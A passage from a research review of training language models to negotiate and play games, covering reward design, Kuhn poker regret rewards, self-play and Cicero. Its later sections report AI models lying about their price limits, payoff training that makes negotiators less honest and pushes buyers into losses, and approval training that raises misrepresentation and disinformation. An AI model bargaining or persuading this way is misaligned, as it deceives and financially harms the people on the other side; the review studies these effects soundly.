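A reward can teach a model to walk away only if it ranks a good deal above no deal and no deal above a bad one. Only the two reward designs of Liu and colleagues rank outcomes this way. Their trained models almost never made deals beyond their limits, while the 8B seller in the study by Bergemann and colleagues returned to or exceeded its original rate of bad deals. The models and markets differ too much for a strict comparison, but Bergemann and colleagues themselves recommend adding a penalty for deals beyond the limit.

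The penalty for no deal also affects how hard a model bargains when a deal is possible. Suppose a seller can accept an offer worth 0.4 or hold out for 0.6, at the risk of getting no deal. If failing to reach a deal scores 0, holding out gives a higher average score when it succeeds more than 67 per cent of the time, because 0.67 × 0.6 is about 0.4. If failing scores −0.3, holding out has to succeed more than about 78 per cent of the time, so a seller trying to maximise its score should give in more readily. This is reasonable in the contracts of Tabacof and Joglekar, where the seller has no alternative to a deal, but it would harm a seller with another buyer waiting.

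The right payoff for no deal depends on what the party can do next. If a buyer values the bicycle at 60 and another shop sells the same one for 48, the buyer can gain 12 by leaving, so a deal at 50, which gains only 10, is worse than no deal. The reward will train the buyer to overpay unless the designer either adds the value of the alternative to the payoff for no deal or lowers the buyer's limit to 48 and leaves that payoff at 0.

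The training cases matter as much as the payoff values. Hua and colleagues' marketplace always has an acceptable price, so a model never has a good reason to leave. Even a heavy penalty for bad deals would teach it only to stay within its price limit and keep negotiating. In Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, about a third of the cases have no acceptable price, so a model could learn when to stop, but their reward did not teach it to do so.

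### What payoffs leave out

Each negotiation in these experiments starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the payoff doesn't reward goodwill. Suppose a buyer with a limit of 50 pushes a seller down to 42, gains 8, and never hears from that seller again. At 45, the seller would have come back twice, and the buyer would have gained 15 over three sales. A reward based on a single sale favours 42. Designers could reward the total over a series of sales, but they would have to simulate how sellers remember and respond to hard bargaining. If the simulated sellers are too forgiving, the model will learn that hard bargaining doesn't reduce later gains.

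Computed payoffs also cover only the preferences that someone has put into the formula. In Tabacof and Joglekar's contracts, for example, if a seller writes "delivery_day" where the program expects "delivery", the parties can agree on a date that the score does not count. For most versions of the sellers, between 27 and 44 per cent of deals contained at least one such term. A program can match names more flexibly, but it can do less about a preference that the user never mentioned, such as buying from a neighbour rather than a stranger, or one that the user discovers only after seeing what is on offer.

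In the meeting-scheduling task, the model receives a number for the value of each free slot on its user's calendar. Few people could produce such numbers, and fewer would want the model to insist on a slot worth 0.9 over one worth 0.8 when the other person has to pick up a sick child. The formula rewards the model for insisting, because a slot that suits the other person better usually scores lower for the user.

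For some negotiations, nobody can write down the payoff. Two sisters dividing their late mother's belongings may care about fairness, about particular objects for reasons they cannot explain, and about still speaking to each other afterwards. A formula would have to put these on one scale before the sisters have talked and worked out what they want. Human judgement is therefore hard to avoid. People could compare whole outcomes, as in the comparison Oh and colleagues used to weigh price against getting the right item, or the sisters could answer questions during the negotiation.

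## Training toward equilibrium play

In two-player poker, chips are the payoff and one player's gain is the other's loss. This avoids the problem of deciding what to value and lets a program compute an equilibrium and grade each bet against it. The payoff training described so far teaches a model to beat its training partner, whereas this grading teaches it an equilibrium strategy, which limits what any opponent can win from it.

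### A bluff in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is a small version of poker with three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put 1 chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player can check (pass) or bet another chip. A player facing a bet can call by matching it, or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

Suppose the first player bets the jack with probability α and the king with probability 3α, where α is at most 1/3. If the opponent holds the queen, the first player is equally likely to have the jack or the king, so a bet is a bluff with probability α/(α + 3α) = ¼. Calling risks 1 chip to win 3, so its expected gain is ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0, the same as folding. In equilibrium, the opponent calls with the queen a third of the time, which makes bluffing with the jack worth the same as checking it.

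Suppose a model learns to play first against a partner who always folds the queen. Checking the jack loses 1 chip. Betting it wins 1 if the partner has the queen and loses 2 if the partner has the king and calls, for an average loss of 0.5. Rewarding the model for chips won therefore teaches it to bluff with every jack. If it also bets every king, a new opponent with the queen can exploit it, because half the bets that opponent faces are bluffs and calling them all averages 1 chip better than folding.

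Equilibrium play can also win less from weak opponents. With α = 1/3, the model bluffs with a third of its jacks, so it collects only a third of the extra chips that bluffing could win from an opponent who always folds. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent, not a language model, that tries to combine equilibrium play with exploiting weaknesses by using its record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Kuhn poker and the slightly larger game of Leduc Hold'em, it exploited weak opponents, including types it had not met in training, and played more soundly against strong ones.

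### Why a rater would mislabel the bluff

Against an equilibrium opponent, bluffing with the jack loses 2 chips in two thirds of hands and wins 1 in the rest, so it loses 1 chip on average, the same as checking. But a rater who sees the model bet the jack and get called by the king might mark the bet as a mistake, because it lost 2 chips and checking would have lost only 1.

More comparisons would not correct the label. A rater who compares many bluffs with many checks by their results will prefer the check two thirds of the time, and a Bradley-Terry reward model will score the check ln 2 (about 0.69) higher. Training then discourages bluffing. If the model stops bluffing but still bets its kings, an opponent with the queen can safely fold to every bet. The model's king then wins 1 chip from the queen instead of an average of 4/3. The loss from never bluffing appears in hands where the model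 holds the king, so a rater looking only at hands with the jack would never see it.

The important quantity is how often the model bets jacks compared with kings, which cannot be measured from a single hand. Rating each action by its true average value would not help either, because betting and checking the jack are worth the same at equilibrium. The same problem arose in matching pennies, where equal rewards left a 70/30 policy unchanged.

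### From regret to a reward for each action

Poker solvers find the right frequencies by tracking regret. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) defines regret as the gap between a player's total result and that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. For example, a player with the queen folds to ten bets, five of which were bluffs. Calling every time would have won 3 chips against each bluff and lost 1 against each of the other bets, so the regret is 5 × 3 − 5 × 1 = 10 chips, or 1 per hand.

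*No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) explains that if each player's average regret in a two-player zero-sum game is at most ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. Neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy alone.

Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, divides the problem into separate decisions. It groups positions that a player cannot tell apart, such as facing a bet with the queen when the other card might be the jack or the king. For each group, the solver repeats four steps:

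1. Calculate what each action would earn, weighting the hidden possibilities by how likely the cards and the opponent's play are to lead to them.
2. Subtract the value of the player's current mix of actions.
3. Add the difference to a running total for each action, its cumulative regret.
4. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their positive totals.

Against a first player who bets every jack and king, calling with the queen is worth 1 and folding is worth 0. A player who calls half the time earns 0.5, so calling has a regret of 0.5 and folding has a regret of −0.5, before the weighting. The solver's next strategy is to call every time. Bluffing then becomes unprofitable, so the first player starts to bluff less. The strategies may keep oscillating, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that their average converges to equilibrium.

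Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, use a solver's cumulative regrets to reward a language model. The reward for an action a is

R(a) = (r(a) − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r is the cumulative regret and the mean and standard deviation cover all the actions available at that point. The model gets a score for every move, without waiting for the end of the hand, and lucky cards do not affect it.

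However, the scaling discards useful information about the size of the regrets. Regrets of 0.5 and −0.5 give rewards of 1 and −1, and so do regrets of 0.005 and −0.005. Every decision in Kuhn poker has two options, so the formula gives one the full reward and the other the full penalty unless they are exactly tied. At equilibrium, calling and folding with the queen are almost tied in the solver's totals, and a small remaining difference could push the model towards always choosing one of them. The KL penalty in training limits this effect but does not indicate how often the model should call.

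### Imitation, regret rewards and tools in poker

Dai and colleagues first tested released models against four conventional poker programs. One was CFR+, a faster form of CFR, and the other three were trained by reinforcement learning. In Leduc Hold'em, which has six cards and two rounds of betting, GPT-4.1-mini beat two of the programs trained by reinforcement learning but lost to CFR+. In one hand of Texas Hold'em, GPT-4o wrote that calling was the best decision, but then it folded. It had also described its cards as marginal, although they had about a 60 per cent chance of winning.

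The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In the imitation stage, the model learned from about 5,000 examples in which CFR+ chose the actions and GPT-5-mini wrote explanations in the style of a professional. The next stage used either the regret reward or self-play, in which the model learned only from the results of games against a copy of itself.

The table shows chips won or lost over 100 games. Each pairing played 50 deals twice, with the seats swapped, and the averages include CFR+.

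| Training | Kuhn: average against four programs | Kuhn: CFR+ | Leduc: average against four programs | Leduc: CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −36.0 | −36.0 | −73.0 | −68.5 |
| Regret reward only | −1.5 | −5.0 | −59.3 | −55.0 |
| Imitation, then self-play | −0.3 | −14.0 | −111.6 | −103.5 |
| Imitation, then regret reward | 5.3 | −2.0 | −44.8 | −34.0 |

**Imitation.** The experiment has no gameplay result for imitation alone, so its effect has to be inferred. Adding imitation before training with the regret reward improved the average result by about 7 chips in Kuhn poker and 15 in Leduc. But imitation followed by self-play did worse in Leduc than no training.

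After training, the same model lost more chips, but its explanations looked much more professional. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as the judge, scored its use of game-theoretic principles in Leduc at 1.89 out of 2, up from 0.95 before training. Anyone choosing between the two versions by reading their reasoning would probably have picked the trained one.

In Leduc, the model that Dai and colleagues trained only on the regret reward won 2.5 chips from GPT-4.1-mini, compared with a loss of 59.5 before training. It also improved against every other opponent that the untrained model had faced. The regret reward therefore seems useful by itself, though more so after imitation. Dai and colleagues write that it brought no improvement without imitation, citing a loss of 64.5 chips to GPT-4.1-mini, but their results table lists that loss under the self-play version.

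Small differences in the table could be due to luck. Every hand of Kuhn poker moves 1 or 2 chips, so luck alone would typically shift a total over 100 independent hands by at least 10. Replaying the deals with the seats swapped removes some of this noise, but a loss of 2 chips to CFR+ is still hard to distinguish from a loss of 5. A hand of Leduc can move up to 14 chips, so luck affects Leduc totals even more.

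In the last experiment, the model could consult a solver during play. It described the position, and the solver returned an action, the chance of winning and the opponent's likely cards. The model first learned to imitate 5,000 examples of such queries. It then trained on a reward of 1 for choosing the solver's action and −1 for any other, plus terms for correct formatting and successful queries.

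This model, called ToolPoker, lost 3 chips to CFR+ in Leduc and averaged a gain of about 7 against the four programs. In Limit Texas Hold'em, which uses a full deck, it lost 5 chips to a solver-based program and averaged a gain of 45. The model trained with imitation and the regret reward had averaged a loss of about 78 in that game. Without the reward for matching the solver's action, ToolPoker lost 54.5 chips to CFR+ in Leduc. ToolPoker's remaining mistakes included misdescribing the position and ignoring the solver's answer.

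ToolPoker shows that a language model can learn to operate a solver, but it says little about the model's own strategic ability.

### SpinGPT and the single correct action

*SpinGPT* (Maugin and Cazenave, 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play Spin & Go, a fast online poker tournament for three players. In the first stage, the model imitated 320,000 decisions Maugin made as a professional player. In the second, it trained on 270,000 hands from a solver, mixed with 50,000 of the human hands so that it would not forget what it had learned. This stage used ORPO, an algorithm that makes the preferred action more likely relative to others. Maugin and Cazenave call it reinforcement learning, but it resembles DPO more than learning from the results of games.

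For each solver hand, the preferred action was the one with the highest expected value. This can remove randomisation that the strategy needs. When a solver mixes two actions at equilibrium, they have the same expected value. With the queen in Kuhn poker, an approximate solver might value calling at 0.001 and folding at 0. The training label would then be "call" every time, although the equilibrium is to call a third of the time. An opponent could then stop bluffing and bet only the king. Drawing each label at random from the solver's mix would preserve the frequencies under ordinary imitation training.

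Accuracy scores can hide this problem. Maugin and Cazenave give the example of an expert who raises with a certain hand 70 per cent of the time and calls otherwise. A model that copies this mix perfectly will match the expert's recorded action 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always raises will match it 70 per cent. SpinGPT chose the solver's action in 78 per cent of test decisions, allowing for small differences in bet size, but this figure does not show whether it mixed its actions correctly.

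After the second stage, the model beat the imitation-only version by 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, with a margin of error of 7.2. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets, used here as a unit for measuring winnings.

The imitation-only model played Slumbot, an outside program and former competition champion. It first lost heavily because it kept betting all its chips, which suited the small stacks in its training data. After the researchers added a rule that replaced those bets with smaller ones, it won 13.4 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 12.9. The final model has not played Slumbot.

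### Reducing regret without a solver

Regret can also guide training without a solver, as long as the researcher knows what each available action would have earned. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) identified simple cases in which GPT-4's average regret did not shrink over time, and proposed training models on a regret-based loss that requires no labels for the best action.

*Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. The researchers have the model make many sequences of decisions, train it on those with low regret, and repeat the process. Because the model writes its own reasoning, it does not have to copy a known algorithm. Park and Ozdaglar report that training on regret signals led models to adapt successfully in single-agent tasks.

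Ordinary reinforcement learning can reduce regret too. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 on repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. The 27-billion-parameter version reasoned correctly 87 per cent of the time, but in 58 per cent of those cases it still chose the option with the best payoffs so far instead of exploring, as its reasoning called for. Training on the payoffs lowered regret in the two smaller versions. The options did not respond to the model's choices, so the result does not show that the models would cope with an opponent who adapts.

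For games, Park and Ozdaglar offer a theoretical result about a much simpler model, with a single layer of the attention mechanism that language models use. They show that training on squared regret has a stationary point, a setting where the gradient is zero, at which the model plays

π(a) ∝ exp(k · G(a)).

G(a) is the total that action a would have earned so far, and k shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. After ten bets, five of them bluffs, calling each time with the queen would have earned 10 and folding 0. With k = 0.1, the model would call the next bet 73 per cent of the time. If the bluffs stopped, the total for calling would fall and the model would call less often. This rule keeps regret low, so if both players in a two-player poker game follow it, their average play approaches equilibrium.

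The result shows that a regret loss can produce an adaptive strategy without any examples of one. It does not guarantee that training will reach this point, and a full language model may behave differently.

### Self-play in SPIRAL

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model without a solver or a regret calculation. The model plays both sides of a game, so its opponent improves as it does. The winner earns 1 and the loser −1. The training games are tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple trading game. Because the reward ignores the margin of victory, the best bluffing frequency may differ from the one in ordinary Kuhn poker. The reward also gives players in the trading game no reason to look for trades that help both sides.

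One seat in a game usually has an advantage, which makes learning unstable when one model plays both. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the results for each seat in each game and subtracts it from the reward. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a draw counts as −0.4 for that player and 0.4 for the other. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

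The table shows win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the model did not train against. The average also includes three games the model did not train on.

| Player | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Trading game | Six-game average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 24.5% | 31.3% | 8.2% | – |
| Base model | 17.5% | 21.5% | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 52.7% | 48.5% | 46.2% | 57.6% |
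| After self-play on three games | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.2% | 59.5% |

Self-play training greatly improved the base model, but the base model had done worse than random moves in two of the games, so some of the gain may come from learning to make legal moves in the required format. The instruction-tuned model did almost as well as the self-play model on average and considerably better in the trading game.

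Throughout training, the model won between 50 and 52 per cent of games against a version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues interpret this as steady improvement, but a model that had stopped improving, or was cycling between strategies that beat each other, could have a similar win rate. Beating earlier versions also does not guarantee good play against unfamiliar opponents, as the Werewolf training showed.

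Liu and colleagues' central claim is that training on the games also improves general reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter base model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and other subjects rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the score only to 39.7. They found habits such as working through cases and calculating expected values in both the games and the mathematics answers, and suggest that the model carried them over from the games.

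The gains were much smaller for models that had already received further training, at 2.0 points for an instruction-tuned Llama model and 1.4 for a DeepSeek reasoning model. Self-play may therefore mostly bring out abilities that base models already have, such as writing out a solution in steps, which other kinds of training also encourage. Training a base model for equally long on a simple task with no opponent would help show whether the competition matters. Better reasoning also doesn't show that a model plays closer to equilibrium, since it can improve at mathematics and still bluff too often.

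### When people use a different equilibrium

Kuhn poker has many equilibria, one for each value of α from 0 to 1/3, but a player does not need to know which one the opponent has chosen. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium strategy does equally well against any other. This does not hold for all games. Maugin and Cazenave point out that with three or more players, following an equilibrium no longer guarantees that a player won't lose.

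Bargaining has this problem even with two players. In the bicycle sale where both parties write down a price, both writing 47 is an equilibrium, and so is both writing 45. Two copies of a model might learn through self-play to write 47 and trade every time. If the model then sells to people who expect an even split, it writes 47, they write 45, and nobody trades. This failure would not appear during training because both copies follow a convention that people do not share.

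This problem arose in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Players negotiate in private, without binding promises, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) studied the game without messages in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. An agent trained purely by self-play was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games.

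Cicero, which Meta's researchers presented in *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy* (2022), combines a language model with a planning algorithm. A model trained on human games predicts each player's moves from the board and the messages. The planner improves on these predictions while staying close to human play, and Cicero uses the result to choose its move. Its planned moves also guide the language model that writes its messages. Filters then remove messages that make no sense or would damage Cicero's position.

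The planner's rule has the form

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a, Q(a) is its expected value given what the others are likely to do, and λ sets how closely to follow human play. Suppose people support an ally 80 per cent of the time and attack 20 per cent of the time, and attacking is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 1, the planner attacks 22 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1, it attacks 40 per cent of the time, and with λ = 0.01, almost always.

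This is the same formula as in preference training with a KL penalty, but it starts from a record of what people do, and its values depend on the predicted moves of the other players. The human data provides conventions that self-play cannot discover, and raters do not have to judge which move is best.

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of players who played more than one game. Cicero could therefore do well while staying close to human play, although the league results do not show how much of its success came from its planning and how much from its messages.

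Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) examined the messages more closely in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed them but struggled with persuasion and deception, and the researchers concluded that it relied mainly on strategy. Its results are therefore better evidence for planning anchored to human play than for skill in negotiation.

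### Win rates and exploitability

Most of these experiments measure how well a model does against opponents that the researchers chose.

| Work | Measure of play | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Chips won or lost | Poker programs and other language models |
| Maugin and Cazenave | Agreement with recorded actions, big blinds won | Slumbot and an earlier version |
| Liu and colleagues, SPIRAL | Win rate | Gemini models and versions of itself |
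| Cicero | League score | People |
| *Beyond Reasoning* | Estimated exploitability | Agents trained to beat it |

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) estimates exploitability for Solly, an agent that learned Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, through self-play. The researchers froze Solly at several points in its training and trained new agents to beat each frozen version. The new agents had increasing trouble beating later versions. The estimate can still be too low, because a better agent might find weaknesses that these missed.

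Playing against an equilibrium program cannot replace this test. In Kuhn poker, a first player who bets every jack and every king bluffs too often, but does exactly as well against an equilibrium opponent as one who bluffs correctly, because the opponent still calls with the queen only a third of the time. ToolPoker's small losses to CFR+ therefore do not show that it would be hard to exploit.

Researchers could measure a language model's exploitability almost exactly in single hands of Kuhn poker, because the game has only twelve decision situations, six for each player. They could ask the model to act many times in each situation, estimate how often it chooses each action, and calculate the best response. The result would show whether training on regret had taught the model to mix its actions, or only to always call or always fold with the queen.

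## Effects on honesty and joint gains

A model that bargains well for itself may mislead the other side, and it may also lose deals that would have benefited both. In the bicycle sale, suppose a buyer with a limit of 50 falsely claims a limit of 43. If the seller, whose limit is 40, believes this and sells at 43, the lie has shifted money to the buyer, but the joint gain, which economists call total welfare, is still 10. If the seller has also claimed to need at least 46 and neither backs down, there is no deal and the joint gain is zero. A reward based only on the buyer's result doesn't penalise the lie, and a failed deal reduces it only by the buyer's lost share of the gain.

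### Better-informed models that got less

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studied honesty and welfare together by having five released models haggle over cheap groceries. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller each sent a message and a price at the same time. They traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so every trade was worthwhile. The conditions differed in whether each side knew the other's exact limit or only the range it came from, and each model was run in 80 negotiations per condition.

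Each model negotiated with itself. The table covers the conditions in which only one side knew both limits. GPT-5.2 rated the informed side's honesty about its limit on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), where 2 meant withholding information without misleading anyone.

| Model | Informed seller: buyer's share | Informed seller: honesty | Informed buyer: seller's share | Informed buyer: honesty |
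|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.1% | 1.09 | 68.2% | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4% | 1.04 | 63.6% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 1.20 | 61.8% | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.2% | 1.13 | 66.6% | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.3% | 1.25 | 64.3% | 1.23 |

The side that knew less got the larger share every time, although the theory that Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite predicts the opposite. They suggest that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side conceded towards it.

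A calculation shows how this could happen. For a bag of rice, the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00. Suppose the limits are $1.65 and $2.55. A buyer who knows only the seller's range can open at $1.20, well below the seller's limit. A seller who knows the buyer's limit has no reason to ask for more than $2.55. If they then concede at the same rate, they meet at about $1.88, and the buyer gets 75 per cent of the surplus. An informed seller could avoid this by holding out for a higher price.

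This conflicts with theory less than it appears to, because the cited results concern games in which one side can make a final offer or use delay to signal its limit. When both sides name prices at the same time, many divisions of the gains can be equilibria. But the models failed to benefit from valuable information, much like the informed car sellers that Cosentino and colleagues tested.

The informed models' honesty scores were close to 1, the rating for claims that mislead without being strictly false. Some claims were plainly false. In a sale where neither side knew the other's limit, Claude Opus 4.7 was selling a loaf of bread and could go as low as $1.32. It told the buyer that $1.50 barely covered the flour and time, and later that it couldn't go below $2.30. The buyer, whose limit was $2.64, paid $2.30, so the seller got about 74 per cent of the surplus.

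It is less clear whether such lies usually benefit the liar. Miceli-Barone and colleagues plot each model's average honesty against its average gain and find that the models differ in honesty but hardly at all in gain. However, a model that plays both sides earns an average of half the surplus on every completed deal, whatever it says. Since nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal, the average gains had to be close to 0.5. To find out whether lying helps sellers, the researchers would have to test honest and dishonest sellers against the same buyers.

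### Training one side, then both

Miceli-Barone and colleagues next trained Qwen3-8B with its own share of the surplus as the reward, or zero if there was no deal. In separate experiments, they trained it as a buyer against an untrained seller, as a seller against an untrained buyer, and in both roles against itself. They used GRPO and CISPO, a related algorithm that limits each token's weight in the training update without dropping any tokens.

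The table shows changes from the untrained model when only one side was trained and that side knew both limits. Prices and gains are fractions of the surplus.

| Trained role and algorithm | Price shift in its favour | Change in its own gain | Change in its honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | 0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
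| Seller, CISPO | 0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

The price shift covers only completed deals, while the gain also includes failed negotiations. The seller trained with CISPO had the largest price shift but the smallest gain because it lost many more deals. Its deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the seller trained with GRPO. Every trade in this market was worthwhile, so each failed deal eliminates its entire surplus, and total welfare should fall by 0.28 and 0.13, respectively. The reported changes in the two sides' gains imply even larger losses, so the exact size of the welfare loss is uncertain.

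When the CISPO seller closed a deal, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer went from an average gain of 0.63 to a loss of 0.03. This was direct financial harm to the buyer, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues say, but the buyer's incompetence contributed. A trade requires the buyer's bid to reach the seller's price, so the buyer must have bid above its own limit. Software that blocked such bids, like the check that protected the seller in Liu and colleagues' experiment, would have prevented the loss.

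The sellers became less honest in other conditions too. When neither side knew the other's limit, the trained seller's honesty fell by 0.74 with GRPO and 0.85 with CISPO.

Training one model in both roles mostly moved prices in the seller's favour, although an even split might have been expected because the same model gains as buyer whatever it loses as seller. When only the buyer knew both limits, the price between two trained copies rose by 0.19 of the surplus with GRPO and 0.22 with CISPO. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO.

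Each role earned only its own share, so the reward gave the model no reason to split the surplus evenly. But the trained copies also closed fewer deals, which reduces total welfare however the surplus is divided. The main text reports a total welfare loss of up to 0.14 of the surplus. According to the appendix, that figure is for a trained seller with an untrained buyer, and the loss for two trained copies in the same condition is 0.08.

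### Bland messages and harder offers

Training changed the model's prices much more than its wording. In one example, a buyer with a limit of $6.17 and a seller with a limit of $4.52 negotiated over a bag of salt. Before training, both talked about finding a fair price. The buyer bid its limit of $6.17, the seller asked for $5.50, and they traded at $5.84. After self-play, their pleasantries were almost the same, but the buyer bid $5.50 and the seller asked for $7.00. They settled at $6.50 in the next round, above the buyer's limit.

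A rater who read only these messages would have little reason to prefer one negotiation to the other. Politeness also persisted after payoff training in Tabacof and Joglekar's contract negotiations, so polite wording is weak evidence that a model's bargaining has stayed the same. Developers checking a trained negotiator for safety should show raters the offers and limits along with the messages.

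In the salt sale, the judge lowered the seller's honesty score from 2 to 0, the rating for an outright lie about its limit, but the seller's opening message made no claim about its limit. The judge had access to the offers and both limits, so it may have scored a very high asking price as dishonest. If so, part of the measured fall in honesty reflects harder bargaining rather than lying. To separate the two, researchers could ask some raters to mark false statements in the messages with the offers hidden, and others to judge the complete record.

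GPT-5.2 was the only judge of honesty, and it was also one of the five released models it rated. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained only Qwen3-8B, and they disabled its extended reasoning to save computing time. A model that can plan at length before each offer might learn to lie more skilfully, or to avoid offers that lose the deal.

The researchers ranked the 16 attempts at each negotiation and rewarded the rank instead of the surplus. The buyer also became less honest when they trained it on the surplus directly, so the loss of honesty doesn't depend on the ranking, though the size of the loss can. The buyer's honesty fell by 0.30 with GRPO, almost as much as with ranking, but by only 0.18 with CISPO.

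### Competing for an audience's approval

Misleading claims can also increase when the reward is approval instead of a price. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of each text from a real product description, candidate biography or news article. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people with different backgrounds, commented on the versions and chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred and to predict the audience's comments. Both models were instructed to stay truthful.

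The win rate in the table is how often the audience preferred the trained model to the original, so 50 per cent means no improvement. The other figures are how often GPT-4o found each kind of harmful content before and after training.

| Task and type of content | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: content | Llama: win rate | Llama: content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
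| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Such claims remained rare, but for Qwen, misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 13 pitches in a thousand, a large relative increase.

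El and Zou's results do not always show the trade-off they describe between competitive success and truthfulness. Qwen's pitches became less accurate while its sales hardly improved, and Llama's posts won more approval while containing less disinformation. The abstract makes the trade-off look more consistent by pairing some gains and harms from different models or training methods. For example, it pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in misrepresentation, but the version of Llama with that sales gain had a rise of only 5.7 per cent.

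A second simulated audience, defined by age, income and similar traits, also preferred the trained models. With this audience, misrepresentation rose by 18 per cent on average and populist rhetoric by 19 per cent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The evidence is stronger for exaggerated sales pitches and populist rhetoric than for the other harms. Training another copy on randomly chosen versions would help separate the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

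People also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). They chose the pitch that made them more likely to buy, so the comparisons measure appeal rather than whether the product would suit them. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, satisfaction and actual benefit moved in opposite directions.

### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

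Including the other player's payoff in the reward can protect joint gains. Suppose that in each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns nothing. A model trained only on its own payoff for a single round will learn to defect, because defecting always earns it 1 more than cooperating.

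Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on rewards based on two moral theories:

- The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. With the payoffs above, cooperating with a cooperator gives 6 and defecting gives 4. Against a defector, cooperating gives 4 and defecting gives 2, so cooperation always earns more.
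- The deontological reward enforces a rule. The model receives a penalty for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and nothing otherwise.

The utilitarian model learned to cooperate whatever the other player had done. This makes it easy to exploit, since a player who always defects would earn 4 in every round while the model earned nothing. The deontological model mostly defected after the other player defected, which limits such losses. But its reward doesn't explain this response, because the rule gives the same reward for either action once the other player has defected. Adding the game's own payoff to the rule would reward the model for limiting its losses.

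Training can make a model follow a moral rule in a simple game, but this is harder in other situations. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the games Tennant and colleagues used for testing were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had learned a general principle. In bargaining, it is also hard to recognise a defection. A seller who asks for 47 might be greedy or might be unable to accept less than 46, so a model needs some way to identify cooperative sellers before it can follow a rule against exploiting them.

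Released models also differ in how they respond to a player who defects. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet adapted strongly to opponents that always defected, in a prisoner's dilemma and in a game about contributing to a shared fund. DeepSeek-R1 defected in the prisoner's dilemma whatever its opponent did.

### Advantage alignment and reciprocity

Advantage alignment rewards a model for helping the other side, but only when their interaction has been going well. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues developed it for small neural networks (*Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, 2024), and Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues adapted it to language models (*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, 2025).

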